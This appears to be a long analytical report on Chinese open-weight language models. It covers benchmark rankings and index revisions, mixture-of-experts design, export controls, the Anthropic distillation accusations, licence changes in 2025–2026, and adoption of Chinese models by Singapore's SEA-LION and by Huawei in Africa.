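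China took the lead in performance about seven months before it took the lead in cumulative downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption, because people who want an open model usually choose the best one. Their argument fits DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic better than it fits the Hugging Face downloads of small Qwen models, which ranked far below the top models.

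### Objections to rankings and benchmarks

Meinhardt and colleagues list several reasons to distrust their table. Developers can game leaderboards such as Arena. Many benchmark results come from the developers themselves, and CAISI found that leading models often scored differently when it tested them independently. Benchmarks also vary in quality, and many don't measure what their makers say they measure. Meinhardt and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for comparing Chinese open models with others, especially when an index combines many of them.

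Combining tests reduces the effect of any one test's flaws, but not of a bias that most of them share. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers of open models work harder to raise scores on public ones. An index built mostly on public tests would then understate the gap between open and closed models. This bias should distort comparisons between Chinese and American open models less, since it affects open models from both countries.

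High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index. The Kenyan insurer would learn more from trying several models on a hundred old letters than from any of these rankings.

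### Kimi K3 and the changing index

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. On Artificial Analysis's index, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held.

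Arena's results for K3 were more mixed. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the visible part of a website. But K3 ranked only 11th overall, with 1485 points to Fable 5's 1508, according to 0dev, a small technology site. By the Elo formula, Fable 5 should win 53% of the votes between them, so a model can rank low even when the difference in quality is very small. No Chinese model had taken and held first place in the overall ranking by the summer, according to the State of AI Report.

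Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are comparable only within one version of it. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 44, and placed K3 clearly above both. By October, K3 had a score of 44, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the index in September. It had replaced a test that the best models found too easy with harder ones, and had given more weight to tests with secret questions to prevent gaming.

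A larger revision came in October, just after Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained successor to K3. On launch day, 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it the first time a soon-to-be-open model had come so close to the best. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which scored K3.1 Pro at 46, Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. K3.1 Pro therefore fell from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 behind, although the model itself had not changed.

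Private test questions or answers account for 60% of version 5, so the drop is consistent with Epoch AI's warning. Results on two coding tests in the index are also consistent with it. K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already part of the previous version, with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that Cognition launched the same day as the new index, it scored at most 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%. But the two tests also measure different skills, since FrontierCode counts a change to a program only if the program's maintainers would accept it.

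Secrecy probably isn't the main reason for the drop. The index's weights show where the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 comes from:

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 points |
| HLE-Diamond (hard questions from many fields) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
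| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Together these three tests account for about eight and a half of the 12 points. K3.1 Pro was close to the best closed models at many practical tasks but well behind them in science and expert knowledge, which version 5 tests more. The better version depends on the user, since a company that wants a coding assistant may care little about physics.

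### The gap in late 2026

American companies released stronger closed models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra is five points above GPT-6 Astra, so its score is about 62. The table combines these results with the October scores for open models.

| Model | Weights | Score on version 5 |
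|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | Above GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, US) | Closed | About 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, US) | Closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, China) | Open | 32 |
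| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | Open | 32 |
| Every other released open model tested | Open | 32 or less |

The last row presumably includes Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and all the American open models, but it doesn't show how far behind the American ones were. *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from the data company Surge AI, includes several American open models but is too hard to separate the models it tests. Reflection Beam 1.0, an American open model, scored 1.2%, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.4%, as did one of Google's closed models.

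In October, open models were 12 points behind the leader if K3.1 Pro counts as open, and 26 points behind if it doesn't. Without K3.1 Pro, even Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, beat every open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* called the model open-weight from the start, although the company had only promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis called it the top open-weight model in one article but classed it as proprietary on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page.

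On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model and put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. That matches the October scores, but the gap had already grown to about 16 points against GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and it was even larger against Fable 5.2.

The same article reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier closed American model. Other recent estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's Fall report gives a lag of two to five months.

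These figures are shorter than the seven-month lag for Chinese models partly because they measure open models as a group. In 2023 and early 2024 the best open models were not Chinese, so the group was closer to the top than China was. The counting rules also differ. For its four-month estimate, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is the better one. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. An analyst can also compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it, which shortens or lengthens the lag, or compare smooth trend lines, as scaling01 describes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

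These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models is probably larger than estimated.

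## Releases, technical reports and licences of Chinese developers

Meinhardt and colleagues name 13 organisations in China that release powerful models openly. Five are large technology companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. Seven are start-ups: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. The last is a non-profit research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

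Alibaba and Tencent are both investors in Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so Alibaba has a financial interest in three of the four model families that the Stanford brief profiles.

### Who was still releasing open models in late 2026

At least six of the 13 published strong open-weight models from June 2026 onwards.

| Developer | Open-weight models by the end of 2025 | Open-weight models from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
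| DeepSeek | V2, V3, R1, V3.2 | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash |
| Alibaba | Qwen, up to Qwen3 | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Tencent | Hunyuan models for images, video and 3D objects | Hy4 preview |
| Z.ai | ChatGLM, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | M2 | M3, H3 (a video model) |

Moonshot AI kept its promise to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. K3.1 Pro therefore counts as the best open model in the October rankings.

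The other seven had also released open models by the end of 2025, but most of these drew less attention. Baidu had released its Ernie 4.5 series, Huawei some of its Pangu models, StepFun a large model called Step3 and Baichuan a medical model. 01.AI was still best known for Yi, released in 2023. ByteDance opened its models selectively, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). It released UI-TARS-1.5, which works with software interfaces, and Seed-Coder, which writes code, but competed mainly through apps such as its chatbot Doubao. BAAI had moved much of its effort from models to shared tools and tests.

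It is unclear whether these seven were still publishing strong open language models in late 2026. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported that ByteDance launched a new video generator, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026, but developers can launch a model without publishing its weights.

The brief's list omits two strong developers, the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2-Flash came out too late for the brief's comparison. Hugging Face groups both with companies that used to build only apps and devices. These companies began training their own models after others published strong reasoning models that were cheap to build on. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa asks American readers to imagine Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch.

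Xiaomi remained competitive. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists its MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October 2026. His list includes both open and closed models, so it shows that Xiaomi's model was strong but doesn't establish whether it was open.

The brief warned that the set of leading Chinese models could change within months. The models did change, but the leading companies stayed mostly the same. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were at the top in December 2025 and were still there a year later.

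### Release counts and Baidu's reversal

According to Hugging Face's Spring survey, Baidu added no repositories to the platform in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each added eight to nine times as many in 2025 as in the year before.

These numbers are better evidence of a change in policy than of how much the companies produced. A repository is a folder of files, and a developer may create separate ones for each size of a model, for compressed copies and for versions that run on different software. A single model family can account for dozens of repositories. The survey also gives no starting numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, so it is hard to tell from their increases how much they published.

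In June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Its change of policy was the most striking because its chief executive, Robin Li, had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the decision partly to competition, since the success of freely available models made it harder for companies to keep their own models closed.

Baidu had long maintained PaddlePaddle, an open-source framework for building AI models, and Hugging Face describes the company as having "re-entered" the open ecosystem. The count of zero for 2024 covers only one platform.

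The reversal was also incomplete. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Baidu released "some of" its flagship models, and the model that tied for first place on Arena in December 2025 was probably closed. Baidu had a mixed policy like Google, which publishes its Gemma models but keeps its best Gemini models closed.

### The four model families

Meinhardt and colleagues chose four families to show the range of Chinese models. The strengths listed in the table are based largely on scores the developers reported themselves.

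| | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Z.ai |
| First release | April 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Parameters of the largest model | 235 billion | 671 billion | 1 trillion | 355 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 22 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Smaller models | From 0.6 billion | Distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion | None | Air, 106 billion |
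| Main strengths | 119 languages; images and sound | Mathematics, step-by-step reasoning | Coding, use of tools | Even performance across tasks |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Modified MIT | MIT |
| Technical report | 2 weeks after launch | 2 days after launch | 2.5 weeks after launch | 1.5 weeks after launch |

The table helps to explain the download records. Alibaba has a large cloud business and the resources to maintain many models, so it publishes Qwen in sizes for phones, laptops and data centres. The three start-ups have less computing power and each concentrate on one flagship model. A developer with one graphics processor could run several Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, but no models from the Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5 families.

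The brief wrongly describes the Qwen3 models with 3 billion and 22 billion active parameters as two variants of the largest model. They are separate models of different sizes, as their names in the brief's own ranking show. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion, 22 billion of them active.

GLM-4.5's even performance comes from its training method. Z.ai first trained separate models for reasoning, coding and tool use, then used their outputs to train a single model that could do all three. This kind of distillation, within one company, is uncontroversial.

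### How a mixture of experts works

The largest model in each family is a mixture of experts. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. One part of each layer relates the token to the surrounding text, and another part, which usually holds most of the weights, processes the token further. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token goes through all the weights of both parts. In a mixture of experts, the developer replaces the second part with many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them:

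1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. A small network called the router uses *x* to calculate a score for every expert.
3. The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
4. Each selected expert processes *x*.
5. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores: *y = g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)*, where *E* is an expert's result and *g* its weight.
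6. The result *y* goes on to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

A layer might have eight experts and select two for each token. If the router gives the third expert a weight of 0.7 and the sixth a weight of 0.3, the result is 0.7 times the third expert's output plus 0.3 times the sixth's. The next token may go to a different pair. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns subjects to these networks. The router and the experts develop together during training, and it is often hard to describe what each expert does.

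R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of 1 trillion, or 3.2%. GLM-4.5 and Qwen3 each use about 9%.

Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to 李 (2026), in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*. That is 1.8% of the experts, but 3.7% of the model's parameters are active (104 billion of 2.8 trillion), because some parts of the model process every token. If all the experts are the same size, these shared parts have about 55 billion parameters and the 16 selected experts about 49 billion.

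### What the design saves

A mixture of experts saves computation. For each token, a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. R1 therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need about 1.34 trillion, or 18 times as many. For Kimi K2, the factor is 31.

The real saving is smaller than these factors suggest, because a dense model of the same total size would probably perform better. A fairer comparison would be with a dense model of equal quality, which would have fewer than 671 billion parameters, though nobody can say exactly how many without training it.

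The design does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and a server has to keep all of them loaded. According to Notebookcheck, running Kimi K2 requires 1 terabyte of storage and at least 16 of Nvidia's H20 or H200 chips, even though the model uses only 32 billion parameters at a time. A dense model with 32 billion parameters would need about as much computation per token but could fit on one of these chips.

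Developers can also reduce the memory requirement by storing each weight less precisely. The files of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the files would take up 2.8 terabytes.

Large mixture-of-experts models therefore cost less per request for a company with many customers, since a cloud provider can spread the cost of 16 chips over thousands of simultaneous requests. The Kenyan insurer, with perhaps a few hundred letters a day, would leave such a cluster idle most of the time, so a small dense Qwen model suits it better.

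The new flagships also need more computation than their low proportions of active parameters suggest. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4%, for each token, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. This is a smaller proportion than R1's, but it amounts to about two and a half times as many parameters and so about that much more computation per token. Kimi K3 needs more than three times as much computation per token as K2.

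### Did export controls drive the efficiency?

Meinhardt and colleagues link the popularity of this design in China to American export controls, which leave Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips and so more reason to use less computation. But they also note that developers outside China had already used mixtures of experts, for example in Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

Mixtral, released in December 2023, had eight experts in each layer and used two for each token. US export controls cannot explain Mistral's choice of this mixture-of-experts design, because the company could buy any Nvidia chips it could afford. Google researchers had published the basic idea for language models in 2017, five years before the controls began. OpenAI, which had access to far more computing power than any Chinese start-up, also used the design for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. About 5 billion of that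 model's 117 billion parameters (4.4%) are active, a smaller proportion than in R1.

The controls therefore did not cause the basic design choice. Any company that pays for computation benefits from needing less of it, whether or not it has trouble buying chips.

The shortage more plausibly made Chinese labs work harder on improving the design. DeepSeek used a larger number of smaller experts and added a shared expert that processes every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns. Mixtral selects two of eight experts for each token, which allows 28 combinations. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 select eight of 256, which in principle allows about 410 trillion, so the model can adapt its computation to each token much more finely. People's Daily reports that AI developers around the world then took up this line of work.

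The evidence that scarcity caused such improvements comes mainly from people who have a stake in that claim. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) repeats Moonshot AI's statement that it raised computing efficiency by 250% for Kimi K3 "despite constrained hardware resources". The article doesn't explain what the company measured or what it compared K3 with. Even if the figure is right, it cannot show how efficient K3 would have been with all the chips Moonshot AI wanted.

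李 writes that demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot AI's computing capacity and that the company briefly stopped accepting new subscribers. American companies have had similar problems after popular launches, so the episode is weak evidence about export controls.

Chinese labs have also responded to the controls by using Chinese chips. Huawei announced that two of its systems could run K3.1 Pro, and according to a TechNode headline of November 2026, DeepSeek reportedly planned to train its V5 model on Huawei chips. Training a model is harder than running one because it needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The controls explain support for Chinese hardware much better than they explain mixtures of experts, since developers with free access to Nvidia's chips would have little reason to adapt their models to less powerful chips.

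### The distillation dispute

American companies give a less favourable explanation for the progress of Chinese labs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using its Claude models to improve their own. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

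Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses the three labs of breaking its terms of service and getting around its ban on access from China.

The alleged activity differed greatly between the labs. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* gives these figures:

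| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% | The abilities of each new Claude model, within 24 hours of its release |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 21% | Use of tools, understanding of images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, ways around censorship |

DeepSeek comes first in Anthropic's accusation and in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), but it accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges.

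Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three labs based on internet addresses, payment patterns and data that pointed to individual researchers, according to VPN Central. These are reasonable grounds, but outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with all three labs.

Even if the accusation is entirely correct, it doesn't show how much the labs gained. Notebookcheck reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens before refining it. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or 0.04% of that amount, which is too little text to copy a whole model from.

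A small amount of good data can matter a lot in the last stage of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train its small models to imitate R1. By that standard, Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million could have improved particular skills considerably, and even 150,000 might have helped.

Before Anthropic accused DeepSeek, OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers responded when they submitted their R1 paper to the journal Nature. They told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which may include text written by other companies' AI. This response predates Anthropic's accusation, so it does not address the exchanges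 with Claude.

The dispute mainly affects claims about who leads in developing open-weight AI. People who download Qwen or send requests to DeepSeek count as users wherever the models' abilities came from. But if Chinese labs relied heavily on American models, their high scores would be weaker evidence of independent research. They might also find it harder to keep up if American companies managed to block their access.

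### The move to permissive licences in 2025

A model's licence determines how others may use its published weights. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is almost as permissive and also grants users rights to any of the developer's patents that the material involves, which protects them from a patent suit by the developer.

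Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers were moving towards the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. In 2024 Alibaba limited the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to research, but it later released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek attached more restrictions to V3 in December 2024 than to R1 a month later. Z.ai's first ChatGLM model was for non-commercial research only. Companies had to register before using the next two commercially, and Z.ai used the MIT licence for its open flagship models from GLM-4.5 on, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026).

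Kimi K2 was a partial exception, because Moonshot AI (2025) added one condition to the MIT licence. A company that uses K2 in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in the product. Very few companies are large enough to be affected, and those that are can comply without paying anything. Meinhardt and colleagues mention that some people still consider the condition contrary to the spirit of open source, which traditionally offers everyone the same terms.

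### New restrictions in 2026

In 2026 three of the leading companies began releasing their strongest models under licences that limited who could use them commercially. The models were still free to download.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who needs the developer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April | Every commercial user |
| MiniMax M3 | June | Sellers of products with more than $20 million in annual revenue |
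| Kimi K3 | July | Model-serving companies with more than $20 million in total annual revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Companies that serve models or sell AI work assistants, with more than $50 million in total annual revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | All commercial users in those two lines of business |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | Nobody (Apache 2.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August | Nobody (MIT) |
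| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | Nobody (MIT) |

The new terms mostly target companies that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires such a company to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, counting revenue from all sources. Huxiu points out that a start-up with $19 million in revenue, all from serving models, would need no agreement. But a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need one before earning anything from K3.

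Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that sell access to models already exceed it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent company of this kind, had only about $7.7 million in revenue in 2025. Both can be right, since most of the business belongs to large companies with other sources of income. Moonshot AI used the clause to open talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about receiving up to 30% of their revenue from K3.

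Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max also cover AI assistants for programming and office work, and name Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants. A translation app or a shopping service built on the same model is exempt. The licence thus protects specific Alibaba products from competitors that might use the company's best model.

MiniMax tightened its terms with M2.7, barring all unauthorised commercial use, and users complained. Two months later it loosened them for M3, allowing smaller businesses to use the model if they credited it and notified the company. The terms for its video model H3 exclude users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they obtain separate permission. A MiniMax representative attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit from Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation for the other three.

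Software companies made similar changes before AI developers did. According to Huxiu, from 2018 on MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp restricted the licences of their open-source programs because large cloud companies were selling those programs as services.

The brief was therefore right about 2025, but within a year its account of licences was out of date for the most powerful models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. These models still count as open-weight, and few people would notice a difference. The Kenyan insurer, for example, runs its model internally, which even K3's licence exempts from its conditions, and the small Qwen model it uses has no such conditions.

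The restrictions could matter more for traffic on platforms such as OpenRouter, because the companies that handle these platforms' requests are the ones that need permission. If they found Moonshot AI's terms too expensive, they could switch to a DeepSeek or Z.ai model under the MIT licence. These alternatives limit how much Alibaba and Moonshot AI can demand.

### What the developers do not publish

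The developers of all four families explained their methods in technical reports, and DeepSeek also published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 with a 12-page safety report. Xinhua reports that Moonshot AI released K3 with a technical report and important parts of its training software. Other labs can learn a lot from this material, which is more than most American companies disclose about their closed models.

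The releases mainly omit the training data. A technical report may give the number of tokens, such as the 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, and describe the kinds of text in general terms, but it does not include the text itself. Without the data, other researchers cannot repeat the training, even if they have the computing power. They also cannot check whether a developer used copyrighted books or whether the training data included questions from a benchmark on which the model scored highly.

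OpenAI has not published the training data of its gpt-oss models either, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that full disclosure is uncommon everywhere. Withholding this data therefore doesn't put Chinese models at a disadvantage against their main American rivals. It does make the distillation dispute very hard to settle, because a lab's own training data would be the best evidence of whether it trained on Claude's answers.

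## Adoption by foreign governments and companies

Records of downloads and traffic rarely show who uses a model or why they chose it, but individual cases can. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Singapore's national AI programme, Chinese local governments, unnamed American companies, Huawei's sales of DeepSeek services in Africa, and Alibaba's clients HP and AstraZeneca.

Individual cases of foreign adoption can't show how common it is. Sellers announce the customers they win, while companies that try a Chinese model and reject it have little reason to report it. Most of the evidence about foreign users comes from interested parties, usually the model's supplier. Singapore is the main exception, because the adopter published detailed records.

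### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of language models from AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, calls it one of two national language models under a S$70 million programme. Tan said it was meant to understand the region, not to compete with the world's most advanced models.

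AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch and has built every later one on other developers' models. The table combines the list on AI Singapore's project overview page, *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, with the base models for version 4.5, which team member Montalan (2026) announced in May 2026.

| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
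| 3 and 3.5 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 4 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (a Swiss public project) |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) |

The best-known version is Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Alibaba announced it on 24 November 2025, and TechNode reported the news a day later under the headline *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The headline is nearly right about Meta. No model in version 4 uses Llama, but AI Singapore still included a Llama-based model in SEA-Guard, a set of filters for harmful content that it released in February 2026.

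The second half is misleading, because AI Singapore did not switch to Qwen alone. It had already released a version 4 model based on Google's Gemma 3, on 11 August 2025 according to *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025), a page by Featherless, a company that hosts the model. Meinhardt and colleagues also overstate Qwen's role when they write that Singapore decided to build its "flagship LLM on Qwen3", since Qwen was one of two bases for the large models in version 4.

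Google and Alibaba each describe SEA-LION v4 as if it were built only on their own model. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how the team chose Gemma 3 as the new version's foundation but doesn't mention Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) leaves out Gemma. Tan spoke four days after Alibaba's announcement and named neither company. In Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for AI Singapore's models, calls the use of several base models a deliberate "multi-architectural strategy". He said early in 2026 that his team would expand it.

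### Why AI Singapore used Qwen, and what came of it

AI Singapore gives technical reasons for its choices. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), its documentation page for the model, credits Qwen3 with support for more than 100 languages and advanced reasoning. Google DeepMind lists Gemma 3's ability to process images, its long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and a vocabulary that already handled Southeast Asian languages well. AI Singapore can't have chosen between them on price, because both are free to download.

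Both suppliers also helped with training, Alibaba with technical support for the last stages and Google with computing infrastructure and engineers who sped up the process. A national programme with a modest budget may value such help as much as a slightly higher benchmark score, though none of the three organisations says how much the help mattered.

AI Singapore trained the Qwen model further on about 100 billion tokens of text in seven Southeast Asian languages, equal to about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had used to train Qwen3. Alibaba therefore selected most of the text used to train Qwen-SEA-LION. For the Gemma version, AI Singapore used 500 billion additional tokens in 11 languages. It adapts existing models because the expensive part of the training is already done.

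In November 2025, the Qwen version of SEA-LION ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. Google DeepMind reports that the Gemma version ranked first for Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall. AI Singapore develops both the SEA-LION models and the SEA-HELM test.

Few people download the result. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, its list of the models on Hugging Face, showed these monthly downloads in August 2026, including compressed copies:

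| Base model | Monthly downloads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | about 4,800 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | about 2,300 | 31% |
| Apertus | about 470 | 6% |

Qwen's advantage comes mainly from a smaller model that also reads images. The two large models have similar download counts, 1,320 for the Qwen version and 1,260 for the Gemma version. Alibaba's own Qwen models averaged about 290 million downloads a month in 2026. Singapore's choice therefore adds almost nothing to Qwen's total downloads, but it matters as an endorsement by a respected government programme. Some people use SEA-LION without downloading it, through AI Singapore's website or a hosting company.

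Thian reports one concrete use of SEA-LION, which has helped migrant workers in Thailand with cross-border legal disputes. Pereira said the model could account for the context people came from as well as translate their words. Thian doesn't identify the version used, so it may have been built on Qwen, Gemma or Llama.

Qwen's role grew in version 4.5. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team trained the new model by distillation from a much larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, so both teacher and student are Alibaba's. The Gemma model in the same release is small, so the most capable SEA-LION of this generation is a Qwen derivative. A year after the first announcement, People's Daily was still citing Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 as its main foreign example, without mentioning the Gemma version.

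Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's decision may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers from across Southeast Asia. That is possible, but users don't need Alibaba's cloud to run the model. Alibaba says Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit copy takes up about 16 gigabytes, at half a byte per parameter, so a ministry in Jakarta could use it without renting a server.

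### Huawei's DeepSeek offer in Africa

The Chinese phone and network equipment maker Huawei also rents out computing power through its subsidiary Huawei Cloud. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, so companies like Huawei can sell access to DeepSeek's models. Meinhardt and colleagues point to South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where Huawei had already supplied networks and data centres.

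Stanford's source for South Africa is ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), a text from Huawei Cloud's press office about a workshop in Johannesburg in May 2025. Huawei's managers offered customers three ways to use DeepSeek's R1: writing careful instructions for it, fine-tuning it, or connecting it to their own documents. In the last method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the customer's files for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model with the question. Customers who do this on Huawei Cloud also store their documents there, which is a larger commitment than sending occasional questions.

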